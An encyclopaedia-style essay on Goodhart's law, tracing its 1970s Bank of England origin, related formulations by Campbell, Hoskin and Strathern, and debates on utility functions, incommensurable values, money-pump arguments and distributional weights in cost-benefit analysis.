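# Goodhart's law: whether a single measure of value can be maximised without harm

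## Where Goodhart's law comes from and what it claims

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people make it a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who spent seventeen years as a monetary adviser at the Bank of England and first stated the idea in 1975, in a remark about the money supply. Writers on schools, universities and public administration have since adopted it, as have artificial intelligence researchers, who train systems to raise a score and need that score to remain meaningful. Most people know the law from a one-line version that Goodhart did not write, and the British episode behind the law fits that version less well than one would expect.

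### The money supply after 1971

By the end of 1970, British banks had spent six years under official ceilings on lending. The large high-street (clearing) banks also ran a cartel that set the interest on every deposit account at 2% below Bank rate, the Bank of England's official interest rate. Officials at the Bank thought this system kept the industry from changing, and they wanted to steer credit through interest rates instead. To do that, they needed to know roughly how the quantity of money responds to income and interest rates.

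The Bank of England's economists believed they had reliable equations for the demand for money. In June 1970 Goodhart and Crockett's *The importance of money* reviewed the evidence and added new estimates, but warned that the line between money and other assets is blurred and can move. L. D. D. Price, a colleague, concluded in 1972 that equations of this kind were accurate enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy". Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* quoted that conclusion in 1974 and tested it. The equations assumed that the amount of money people want to hold depends on real income, the price level and the interest they could earn elsewhere, and that each quarter people close a fixed fraction of the gap between what they hold and what they want to hold. The economists fitted separate equations to M1, or narrow money (roughly cash and current accounts), and to M3,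 or broad money, which adds time deposits that pay interest.

The Bank published its reform, Competition and Credit Control, in May 1971, and it was in force by September. The reform abolished the ceilings and the cartel and set a single reserve requirement of 12½% for all banks.

Hacche fitted the equations to data from late 1963 to the autumn of 1971, then compared their forecasts with the next ten quarters. The test was lenient because each forecast used the previous quarter's actual money stock, so errors could not accumulate. The M3 equation's forecasts were still too low in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of them by more than twice its standard error. The M1 equation missed by that much only twice. Over the whole period, M1 grew by about 20% and M3 by about 75%, while companies' holdings of M3 roughly doubled.

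The difference between the two aggregates points to the cause. Once the cartel ended, the clearing banks began to bid for large deposits and to issue certificates of deposit, which are tradable receipts for money left with a bank for a fixed term. Funds moved into M3 from other assets because the deposits counted in M3 now paid better. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, explains that nobody had found the effect in the data because the spread between lending and deposit rates had never moved under the cartel, so no statistical method could estimate its influence.

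After 1971 the spread between lending and deposit rates did vary. Banks competing for market share raised their deposit rates and kept their lending rates low. A company with an unused overdraft could then pay its bills by borrowing and leave its deposits where they were. At times in 1972 and 1973 the spread turned negative, and a company could borrow from one bank, deposit the money with another and keep the difference. Bankers called this the merry-go-round. It increased both bank lending and M3 even though nobody had bought anything. The Bank of England made matters worse when it called for "special deposits" to drain funds from the banks. The banks bid harder for deposits to replace those funds, and the spread narrowed again. At the end of 1973 the Bank gave up and introduced the "corset", devised by Goodhart, which penalised banks that bid for extra interest-bearing deposits.

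He had also foreseen part of the trouble. In February 1971 he advised his superiors that M3 would be a misleading measure after the reform, because people would shift large and uncertain amounts of money into it with little effect on the wider economy. He recommended watching M1 instead. The Bank passed a muted version of this advice to the Treasury, but nothing came of it. He admits that he did not foresee the narrowing of the spread. He still thinks much of the growth in M3 was artificial, but grants that there was also a real and unsustainable boom.

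This is only partly a story about a measure that became a target. Although M3 was the official index and the authorities were paying it more attention than before, Hacche pointed out that they did not control the money stock directly, and no bank was trying to make M3 look high or low. A reform changed what a deposit was worth, and a relation that had depended on the old rules broke down. When Hacche added the interest rate on certificates of deposit from late 1971, the equation fitted better, although its other coefficients also shifted and part of the error remained unexplained. Only the special deposits look like a case of officials breaking a regularity by putting pressure on it.

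### The remark in Sydney

Goodhart described these events at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. The paper is easiest to find as a reprint, Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*. In it, he calls the experience of running the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy", and jokingly gives his own name to the proposition that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

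The regularity Goodhart had in mind can be real. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the example of wedding rings, whose sales in April may well predict weddings in June and births a year or so later. But if a government rationed rings to slow population growth, couples would marry without them and have children anyway.

Goodhart later described the origin of the remark in an encyclopaedia-style entry called *Goodhart's law*, which a central-banking blog has reposted without saying where it first appeared. He refers readers to the 1984 reprint for the wording. He recalls that central banks in several countries adopted monetary targets in the early 1970s, and that each tended to choose the aggregate that had until then shown the most stable relation with national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the aggregates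 that the banks had chosen.

That claim goes further than the British figures, because it suggests that choosing the aggregate did the damage. Chance could explain at least some of it. A bank that compares several aggregates and takes the one with the steadiest record is partly picking the luckiest, and should expect it to be less steady afterwards even if nobody reacts to the choice. Goodhart gives no numbers that would separate the two explanations, and he calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on "limited empirical observation", so the original case is weak evidence for a general law. He said much the same about the remark to an interviewer quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, complaining mildly that a line in a speech had made him better known than hundreds of academic articles.

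### Campbell, Lucas, Hoskin and Strathern

Several other people said something similar at about the same time or soon after. The versions describe different failures, though readers often treat them as interchangeable.

Goodhart's law is most similar to the Lucas critique, which the American economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. As Steele explains it, a statistical relation that depends on the policy in force when the data were collected cannot predict what will happen under a different policy. The M3 equations fit this description very well. Unlike Goodhart, Lucas also offered a solution, which was to build the model from the way rational people would respond to a change of policy, so that its forecasts might remain valid after the change. Steele therefore finds Goodhart the more pessimistic of the two, and suspects him of overstating his case for effect. Goodhart thinks, as he writes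 in *Goodhart's law*, that his law contains the core of Lucas's point and adds the conduct of the authorities, who want to show that they have met their target and may ignore manipulation of the figure by the people they regulate.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who wrote about how to evaluate social programmes, claimed that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more it attracts "corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His example was school testing. Achievement tests are a good guide to a school under ordinary teaching, but when the scores become the purpose of teaching, they become less informative and the teaching gets worse, so pupils lose some of their education. This harm has no counterpart in Goodhart's and Lucas's versions, in which a policymaker loses a reliable guide.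 In the same paper, which an evaluation journal reprinted as Campbell (2011), he praised psychologists for their willingness to use, critically, measures that they knew to be partly biased, and he did not conclude that people should abandon such indicators.

The language of measures and targets came twenty years later from Hoskin (1996), a writer on accounting. In *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, he gave Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Hoskin left out Goodhart's "tend to" and his mention of statistical regularities. He was interested in people who must answer for their results, and he thought the law followed inevitably from the modern practice of holding them to account by numbers.

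The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern took the idea from him. Her paper on audit in British universities, *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), contains the sentence that people usually quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper second, the degree class that most British students hope for. The more everyone expects to get one, the less an employer can learn from it about any particular graduate. This can happen without anyone cheating or learning less, because the class stops distinguishing between people when so many of them reach it. None of the other versions makes that point.

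Campbell probably deserves the credit for the general idea, although Goodhart spoke in 1975 and Campbell's best-known paper is from 1976 and reached a journal in 1979. Jeff Rodamar has argued that versions of Campbell's law go back to 1969, and *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) puts Campbell first and Goodhart second, each working independently. Goodhart supplied the name and the monetary case. Hoskin later reworded the law, and Strathern reworded Hoskin's version into the famous sentence.

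### The terms, and four ways a measure can fail

Suppose someone new to a city wants a good dinner. Their goal, written G, is a dinner they would actually enjoy. The average star rating on a review site is a measure, written M, which is a number that a fixed rule assigns to each restaurant. They can't taste the food in advance, so they use the rating as a proxy. If the site lists restaurants in order of rating and customers follow the list, restaurants are rewarded for a high rating, and the rating has become a target. Optimisation pressure is how hard a process searches for high values of the measure. A diner who picks the top-rated restaurant out of five thousand applies much more of it than one who picks the better-rated of two.

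*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses "Goodhart effect" for any case in which optimisation makes the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy collapse, and distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

- Regressional: whoever picks the highest scores on an imperfect measure also picks the largest errors in its favour. The top restaurant of the five thousand is probably good, and has probably also been lucky in its reviewers.
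- Extremal: a hard search reaches cases unlike the ones in which anyone observed the relation between measure and goal. Among ordinary restaurants a higher rating means better food, but a perfect score may belong to a place with three reviews.
- Causal: the person who relies on the measure intervenes, and the intervention itself changes what connects the measure to the goal. If the site deletes every one-star review, the city's average goes up and nobody eats any better.
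- Adversarial: someone else, with aims of their own, acts on the measure or exploits the fact that others rely on it. A restaurateur who knows that diners follow the ratings can buy five-star reviews.

Regressional and extremal failures require only selection; nobody has to react to the measure or even know that it is in use. Manheim and Garrabrant regard regressional failure as unavoidable with any inexact measure. They classify Campbell's law as adversarial. The British case fits best as a causal failure, since the authorities' own reform broke the link between M3 and spending. The mechanisms often occur together, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that their categories do not match what Goodhart and the others originally discussed.

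### Two separate claims

People who object to running things by a single number often do not say which of two objections they mean. One is that value and intelligence are not single quantities, so a sum of money or an IQ score leaves something out however carefully it is calculated. The other is that maximising a proxy does harm even when the goal is a single quantity, because the proxy diverges from the goal when people optimise for it.

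Whether something valuable is a single quantity is a separate question from whether it is safe to rely on a measure of it. A diner could rank every dinner of their life on one scale of enjoyment and still do badly by trusting the top of the list. A household can check its bank balance every month without harm, as long as it knows that the balance is not what its life is worth. Proving that intelligence is one quantity would therefore not show that it is safe to select people by the highest test score, nor would proving that welfare has many parts show that it is dangerous to publish an index of it.

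The classification above bears on only one of these claims. Manheim and Garrabrant define the goal as a function that assigns one real number to each possible state of the world. They therefore assume that the goal is a single quantity, and they still find four ways for a proxy to fail. The case against maximising therefore does not depend on the case against single quantities. But if value is not a single quantity, no such function exists, and there is no single number G for a proxy to diverge from.

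## Whether everything valued can be put on one scale

Economists have worked out quite precisely what conditions someone's preferences must meet before a single number can represent them. The lecture notes *Preference and Utility* (2018) give the standard definition of a utility function, which is that a function u represents a person's preferences if u(x) is at least as large as u(y) exactly when the person likes x at least as much as y. The numbers need not measure pleasure or anything else in the person's head, as long as the option they prefer gets the larger number.

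### From a ranking to a number

Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person likes at least one of them at least as much as the other. They are transitive if someone who likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, also likes x at least as much as z. The ordering of numbers has both properties, so numbers cannot represent preferences that lack either property. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who takes the smaller amount whenever the taste is the same. But they can tell one lump from three, and they prefer three. They therefore prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one, and no three numbers can be ordered that way.

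If a person's preferences over a finite menu of options are complete and transitive, they can be put on one scale. Each option's score can be the number of options the person likes no better than it, and these scores reproduce the person's ranking.

Quantities that vary smoothly, such as litres of water or hours of leisure, need a third condition, continuity, which means that if someone prefers x to y, a small enough change to either leaves the preference as it was. Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that complete, transitive and continuous preferences over bundles of such goods always have a utility function. When more of each good is always better, the proof is simple. For any bundle of water and leisure, there is a bundle with equal amounts of both, in some fixed units, that the person likes exactly as much, and that amount can serve as the utility. This matching bundle exists because, as the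 equal amounts grow from zero, continuity prevents them from going from worse than the original bundle to better without being just as good at some point in between.

Strict priority breaks this condition. Suppose someone puts safety before comfort, so that any gain in safety, however small, outweighs any loss of comfort, and both vary continuously from 0 to 1. This person can rank every option consistently, yet no utility function represents their preferences. If one did, it would give full comfort a higher number than no comfort at each level of safety, leaving a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different levels could not overlap, because this person prefers any option with more safety to any option with less. Each gap would therefore contain a fraction (a ratio of whole numbers) that no other gap contains. But there are more levels of safety between 0 and 1 than there are fractions,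 so the function cannot exist.

*The Foundations of Utility* (Chipman, 1960) showed that lists of numbers can represent any ordering, even one that no single number can represent, if lists are compared like words in a dictionary, by the first entry that differs. If safety comes in whole steps, a single number works too. It can be the number of steps plus half the comfort score, so that comfort can never make up for a missing step. Every real instrument measures in steps, so strict priority is a weak practical argument against a single scale. It is still a counterexample to the claim that anyone who can rank everything can also score everything.

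### What the utility number measures

Utility in Debreu's sense records only the order of someone's preferences. Any other function that puts the options in the same order represents those preferences equally well, so it means nothing to say that one option has twice the utility of another. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made utility record more than an order by looking at choices between gambles. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) sets out their four axioms. The first two, completeness and transitivity, now apply to gambles. Independence says that someone who prefers x to y also prefers a gamble between x and some third thing z to the same gamble with y in place of x. Continuity says that someone who prefers x to y and y to z will prefer y to a gamble between x and z when the chance of x is small enough, and prefer the gamble when that chance is large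 enough.

A person who satisfies all four acts as if they were maximising expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Utility can be measured on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. If these are nothing and £1,000, and the person finds £400 for certain exactly as good as an even chance of either, £400 has a utility of 0.5.

This person's choices between gambles could mean that extra money matters less and less to them, or just that they dislike risk. The figure therefore does not show that the first £400 does them as much good as the next £600. We also cannot use these numbers to compare two people, because each person's zero and unit are arbitrary.

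In 1955 John Harsanyi based an argument for utilitarianism on the axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose that every member of a society satisfies the axioms, that the society's own ranking does too, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are. Harsanyi proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that this does not prove that a good society maximises total welfare, because the utilities in the sum represent people's choices between gambles, and nothing in the axioms makes them amounts of welfare.

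Adding up people's utilities can rank arrangements differently from adding up their welfare. Suppose that each person's utility for gambles is the square root of their welfare, as it might be if they are cautious about risks to their welfare. One arrangement gives two people welfare of 100 and 0, and another gives them 36 each. Total welfare is higher in the first, at 100 against 72, but the equally weighted sum of the square roots is higher in the second, at 12 against 10. Harsanyi's theorem is sound, but it supports maximising the sum of the square roots. A defender can answer that a rational person would be neutral towards risks to welfare itself, so that utility and welfare coincide. That may be true, but it is a further claim about welfare that does not follow from the axioms.

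### Why the averaging rule matters

In 1946 the American psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measures by how far their numbers can be changed without losing or adding information. Numbers on football shirts form a nominal scale, which allows any relabelling. On an ordinal scale, such as Debreu's utility, only the order matters. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility, the zero and the unit can be chosen freely, and differences can be meaningfully compared. A ratio scale, such as weight, has a fixed zero and leaves only the unit open, so "twice as much" is also meaningful.

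People often average ordinal numbers, and the results can be arbitrary. A restaurant with a one-star and a five-star review averages 3 and ranks above a restaurant with a two-star and a three-star review, which averages 2.5. Relabelling four and five stars as 3.2 and 3.5 keeps the grades in the same order, but the first restaurant then averages 2.25 and ranks below the second.

Better scales do not remove the difficulty when a measure combines several things. Suppose A scores 0.9 on one dimension and 0.3 on another, while B scores 0.58 on both. A has the higher arithmetic mean (the sum of the scores divided by two), but B has the higher geometric mean (the square root of their product), because uneven scores lower the geometric mean. The table also shows the effect of changing the unit or zero point on the second dimension alone.

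| Second dimension | Arithmetic mean, A | Arithmetic mean, B | Geometric mean, A | Geometric mean, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Every score doubled | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 added to every score | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Doubling the scores on one dimension can reverse a ranking by arithmetic mean but doesn't affect a ranking by geometric mean. Moving that dimension's zero point can reverse the geometric ranking but doesn't affect the arithmetic one. The unit and the zero point are both arbitrary, so each ranking depends on an arbitrary choice.

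The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme publishes to compare countries on health, education and income, took the arithmetic mean of its three component scores until 2010 and has used the geometric mean since. Under the old rule, a one-point gain in income made up for a one-point loss in health, however poor a country's health already was. Under the new one, the trade-off depends on the country's current scores. At A's position above, a small gain on the weak dimension counts three times as much as the same gain on the strong one. This is probably closer to what most people think about development, but it makes the choice of zero point for each scale matter more. The index sets zero for life expectancy at 20 years, and a different choice could reorder some countries. Statistics cannot settle how much unevenness to tolerate, so whoever picks the formula makes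 an ethical judgement, which readers of the league table seldom notice.

### Goods that seem to share no scale

All of this assumes that people can rank the options, an assumption utility theory calls completeness. The game theorist Robert Aumann thought it perhaps the theory's most questionable axiom, a remark quoted at the start of *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023). *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) points out that theorists since Leonard Savage in 1954 have struggled to tell someone who is indifferent from someone who cannot compare. Both will pick something if they have to, which weakens the usual defence of completeness, that people do eventually choose.

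Philosophers call goods of the second kind incommensurable, although Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, says the word covers "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Here it means that neither good is better and the two are not equally good. Andersson and Hsieh (2025) retell the standard example, which comes from Joseph Raz, in *Incommensurable Values*, their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, the same legal career with slightly more pay would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. So the careers are not equally good.

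Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. If its judgements are right, no utility function can represent them, because when neither of two numbers is larger, they are equal, and even the smallest addition to one makes it larger than the other.

Philosophers have questioned the judgements. One career may be better, and the person may know too little about the two lives to tell which. Or "better" may be vague in the way that "bald" is, so that it is neither true nor false that law is at least as good as music. John Broome has argued that vagueness rules out incommensurability, but his argument depends on a principle about comparisons, and Andersson and Hsieh report that critics have found many counterexamples to it.

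Chang thinks the argument reveals a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being on a par. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. But Mozart is clearly more creative than a bad sculptor. We can imagine a line of sculptors from that one up to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last. Chang finds it hard to believe that one small step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable in some way.

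These disputes matter less for Goodhart's law than for ethics. If comparisons between goods are vague, many utility functions fit equally well and none is uniquely right. If goods can be on a par or incomparable, no single function fits. There is one number G to aim at only if the difficulty is our ignorance of how goods compare, and in that case nobody knows what G is.

Raz also argued that some goods depend on people's refusing to weigh them. Someone offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month will probably be indignant. Raz thought that a person who regards companionship and money as commensurable has chosen a different kind of life, one without that kind of companionship. He did not conclude that companionship is worth more than money, since that would make anyone who took the money irrational. Chang objects that, on Raz's view, incommensurability depends on which social conventions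 a person has joined.

Elizabeth Anderson, a pluralist about value, holds that to call something good is roughly to say that it makes sense to value it, and that people value different things in different ways. She thinks there is no truth about which good is better overall when the comparison would serve no purpose. A complete ranking of all works of art, for example, would be pointless. Someone who could save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship would ask what they owe to each, not how much each is worth. Chang replies that people do sometimes need the comparisons Anderson dismisses. A museum that can save only some of its paintings from a flood needs at least part of that ranking. The example of the mother is stronger, but it shows only that people can decide without an overall value, and there may still be one.

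A group may be unable to rank its options consistently even when every member can. Suppose three people rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces a cycle instead of a ranking. Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that, with at least three options, no voting rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking while meeting three modest conditions: that the group prefers x to y whenever everyone does, that its ranking of x and y depends only on how members rank those two, and that no single member's preferences always prevail.

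Arrow's rule uses only people's rankings, not how much anyone gains or loses. Sen later showed that comparing welfare between people can avoid Arrow's impossibility result, and that one rule this allows is adding up comparable amounts of welfare. A group that wants one scale therefore has to compare its members' gains and losses, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers do not allow.

### Many ingredients in one function

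Defenders of a single scale can fairly answer that much of the talk about plural values is beside the point, because a goal can have many ingredients and still be one quantity, just as the area of a field depends on both its length and its width. The post *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF* borrows an example from Chang: even if justice and mercy have no common measure, a state's policy of proportional punishment does more for political legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a parking ticket. People make such comparisons easily when they know what the comparison is for.

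This shows that the existence of several values does not imply that there is no overall ranking. It does not answer the small-improvement argument, whose premise is a judgement about whole careers, with all their features already taken into account.

### Whether incomplete preferences can be exploited

A more aggressive reply is that people with incomplete preferences will lose money to anyone who offers them the right trades. Thornley gives the example of an agent who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. An agent who was indifferent between the two would prefer the egg with the dollar.

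Suppose the agent owns the egg. A trader offers the album for it, and the agent may well accept. The trader then offers the egg back in return for the album and a dollar. The agent may accept that too, since they do not prefer the album to having the egg and a dollar less. They now have what they started with, minus a dollar. Philosophers call such a scheme a money pump. Gustafsson, who thinks rationality requires completeness, admits that this version is unreliable, because the agent can keep the album, in which case they have only swapped one object for another.

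He therefore constructs a scheme with four offers, described here with the egg and the album in place of his letters. The owner knows all four offers in advance, and anyone who refuses them all keeps the egg for free.

1. Pay $1, keep the egg, and the trader leaves.
2. Pay $2, keep the egg, and the trader leaves.
3. Swap the egg for the album, and the trader leaves.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1 as well.

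The owner reasons backwards from the last offer, which they might accept or refuse because they have no preference between the egg and the album less a dollar. Refusing the third offer therefore risks leaving them with the album less a dollar, which is worse than the album they could have by accepting, and can lead to nothing they prefer to the album. A cautious owner therefore accepts the third offer. This makes the second offer a choice between the album and the egg less $2, and again they might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks leaving them with the egg less $2, and the best it can lead to is the album, which they do not prefer to the egg less $1. So they accept the first offer and pay a dollar for an egg they already own.

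The reasoning is valid, but Thornley disputes the most important of its many premises. *Money-Pump Arguments* assumes that a choice should depend only on the options still open, not on those the owner has already turned down. Thornley instead proposes a policy of never choosing anything you like less than an option you previously turned down. An owner who follows it and refuses to pay $1 will not pay $2 later, and one who refuses the album will not then take the album less a dollar. They end up with the egg or the album and have paid nothing. Thornley also shows that the policy never requires them to act against a preference, provided that their strict preferences are transitive and that they can foresee the trades and their own later choices. In 2000, Broome had made a similar point about careers. Someone who chooses law over music has in effect also rejected any worse career in music, and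 should take one later only if they disown the earlier choice.

Under this policy, oddly, two people with the same preferences and the same options may have to choose differently because of what they turned down yesterday. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, and argues that planning of this kind has problems once it is stated in detail. But it seems much stranger to pay for one's own egg out of fear of what one might freely do three offers later. The money pump shows that people with incomplete preferences need to remember what they have turned down, not that they need complete preferences.

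Writers on AI safety have revived the exploitation argument, often citing "coherence theorems" to show that a sufficiently advanced system would maximise expected utility. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none shows this. The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern does not mention exploitation. The complete class theorem does say that if a policy fails to maximise expected utility, some other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. A later post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the missing claim precisely and tries to prove it false in general. Completeness also matters more than the other axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for those assume it. A separate paper, *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, argues that even the standard case for transitivity depends on whether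 examples like the lawyer and the clarinettist show incomplete preferences or only indeterminate ones.

### Choosing without a complete ranking

Someone who cannot rank everything may still rank a great deal. Several utility functions together can represent such preferences, with x counted as at least as good as y only if every function gives x at least as high a value as y. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) relies on a theorem by Evren and Ok that a suitable set of functions exists whenever preferences are transitive and continuous, whether or not they are complete.

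Suppose that someone accepts both averages from earlier, the arithmetic and the geometric mean, as reasonable ways to weigh two dimensions and will not choose between them. Then A, with 0.9 and 0.3, and B, with 0.58 on both, are incommensurable for this person, because A has the higher arithmetic mean and B the higher geometric mean. They remain incommensurable if A's first score rises to 0.91, because B still has the higher geometric mean, so the model reproduces Raz's judgement about the careers. An option C that scores 0.5 on both dimensions is worse than A and B on either average, so the person should not choose C but may choose either of the others.

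Sen distinguished a best option, which is at least as good as every alternative, from an unbeaten option, to which no alternative is better. Here A and B are both unbeaten and there is no best option. Sen held that a choice needs only to be unbeaten to be justified. Raz, too, believed that incommensurability is everywhere but does not prevent justified choice, as Boot (2017) notes. Chang disagrees, since on her view a choice is justified only if some positive relation, such as being on a par, holds between the options. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) worked out when such arguments reveal incompleteness and concluded that they need not pose a problem for rational choice. They suggest that, if anything, the problem arises when the underlying ranking is complete.

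Risk is harder to handle. Suppose a person prefers one option to another only if it scores higher on both of two utility functions. One prize scores 3 on the first function and 0 on the second, another scores 0 and 3, and a third scores 1 on both. A coin toss between the first two prizes has an expected score of 1.5 on each function, so the person prefers the toss to the third prize. Yet they prefer neither of the first two prizes to the third. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of options cannot satisfy both the independence axiom and the rule that a better gamble must contain some better outcome, and it takes this kind of result as a reason to doubt independence.

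In a related puzzle from Caspar Hare, one gamble gives an improved legal career on heads and an improved musical career on tails. Another gives the ordinary musical career on heads and the ordinary legal career on tails. The first offers better versions of the same two careers at the same odds, and Hare thinks people should take it. But whichever way the coin lands, its outcome is no better than the other gamble's. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that if people with incomplete preferences must never prefer one option to another that never does worse, their preferences will not be transitive, and that this exposes them to a more serious money pump than the one against incompleteness. Nobody seems to have a theory of incomplete preferences under risk that keeps every principle people find obvious.

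People can still use a set of utility functions to tell when a proxy has failed. If they push a measure so high that they end up with an option like C, which every function in the set ranks below something else they could have had, they have done harm by any standard they accept. But when a measure leads them to A rather than B, they can no longer say how far they are from the true maximum.

### Whether there is a true goal to miss

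In *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of posts about AI systems that learn what people value, Charlie Steiner doubts that there is even a definite set of functions to find. Steiner starts from the fact that people are physical systems. To infer someone's preferences from their behaviour, an observer has to choose a model of that person, and several models may fit the same facts but disagree about what the person wants. In the closing post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner calls the usual picture, in which a proxy drifts away from people's true values, "Absolute Goodhart". Steiner proposes replacing it with "Relative Goodhart", in which an observer can compare one set of inferred values only with another.

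Experimental psychology lends this some support. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) points out that people's stated preferences vary over very short periods, which could be random error around a fixed goal. It also points out that they shift systematically with how the options are presented. Asking in two ways can therefore produce two answers, and more data will not average the difference away. This does not show that there is no true answer, but whoever writes down G has to decide which way of asking counts.

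The objection does not rule out ordinary examples of Goodhart's law. If trainers reward dolphins for each piece of rubbish they bring in, the dolphins may learn to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces, which the trainers did not want under any sensible model of them. Steiner accepts that one can treat such cases as if people had true values. The two pictures differ in unfamiliar situations, where models that agree about everyday life begin to contradict each other. On the usual picture, there could be a wonderful outcome that optimising the proxy would miss. Steiner thinks that the idea of a human preference breaks down in such situations, and that an AI system should be cautious about taking the world there.

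When the models disagree, someone still has to choose between them. Steiner proposes choosing according to how people themselves want to be modelled. Steiner admits this is circular, because those wishes have to be inferred too, and still lists how to elicit them as an unsolved problem at the end of the sequence.

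## What money measures and what it leaves out

Governments have to compare unlike goods every day, even if philosophers disagree about whether such goods can be compared. Officials deciding on a bypass weigh shorter journeys against noise, lost farmland and the risk of accidents, usually by giving each effect a money value. They base that value on willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to get a benefit or avoid a harm. Cost-benefit analysis adds up these amounts for everyone the project affects and compares total benefits with total costs.

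### A pound to the rich and a pound to the poor

HM Treasury's *Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for judging spending proposals, starts from market prices. Where something has no price, officials estimate one from people's behaviour. They can compare house prices near a park with prices further away, or add up the time and fares that visitors spend to reach a nature reserve with free entry. They only ask people what they would pay when good evidence of this kind is missing, because the answers are often biased or inconsistent.

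However it is measured, the amount people will pay for something depends on how much money they have. Suppose that welfare is the logarithm of income, so that a 1% rise in income does everyone the same amount of good. A project is worth £100 to someone who earns £100,000 a year and imposes a £50 cost on someone who earns £10,000. Benefits exceed costs by £50, so the project passes a cost-benefit test. But the richer person's welfare rises by ln(100,100/100,000), or about 0.001, while the poorer person's falls by ln(10,000/9,950), or about 0.005, which is roughly five times as much.

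Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks gave the standard defence of the money test in 1939. The winner could pay the loser £50 in compensation and still be £50 better off. If the winner pays, nobody is worse off, but the test does not require payment. Its defenders reply that governments should choose the projects with the largest total and leave redistribution to taxes and benefits, and that someone who loses from one project will probably gain from another. This is reasonable if losses fall more or less at random, but less so if a poor district gets one motorway after another because its land is cheap.

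The alternative is to multiply each group's gains and losses by a distributional weight that falls as income rises. The Treasury's formula for the weight is

weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3

where officials first adjust incomes for the size and make-up of households. The exponent sets how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer, and an exponent of 1 corresponds to logarithmic welfare. If the national median were £30,000, a pound would have a weight of about 4.2 for people on £10,000 and 0.21 for people on £100,000. The £100 gain would then count as £21 and the £50 loss as £209, and the project would clearly fail.

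British officials may use these weights but usually do not have to. If they use them, they must also show the unweighted figures. Finding out who really gains can be difficult. *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal*, a May 2026 study for the Department for Transport, looked at benefits that pass from one market into another. If a faster railway raises rents along the line, for example, some of the benefit goes to landlords instead of the tenants who take the train.

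In November 2023 the US White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its guidance on judging regulations, to let agencies apply weights with an exponent of 1.4. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke that version and restore the one from 2003, under which agencies describe who gains and who loses but do not weight the totals. American agencies still depart from willingness to pay when they value preventing a death. They generally use the same figure whatever the victims earn, although richer people would pay more to reduce their own risk.

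Arnold Harberger, an American economist, objected in 1978 that weights can justify a great deal of waste. With an exponent of 1.3, a pound is worth about 20 times as much to someone on £10,000 as to someone on £100,000. A programme that took £100 from the richer person and delivered £6 to the poorer one would therefore count as an improvement, even though £94 was lost. Ordinary taxes and benefits lose far less. A pound can still be worth more to a poorer person, but Harberger's point means that officials should compare a project that favours the poor with simply giving them the money.

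HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) found that officials still put too much emphasis on the benefit-cost ratio, which is total benefits divided by total costs. Under the Treasury's new manual, officials may not reject a proposal just because its ratio falls below a threshold, since it may have large benefits that nobody can price. The ratio also depends partly on bookkeeping. If one option raises carbon emissions and another lowers them, officials can enter the difference as a cost or as a benefit, and the choice changes the ratio but not total benefits minus total costs.

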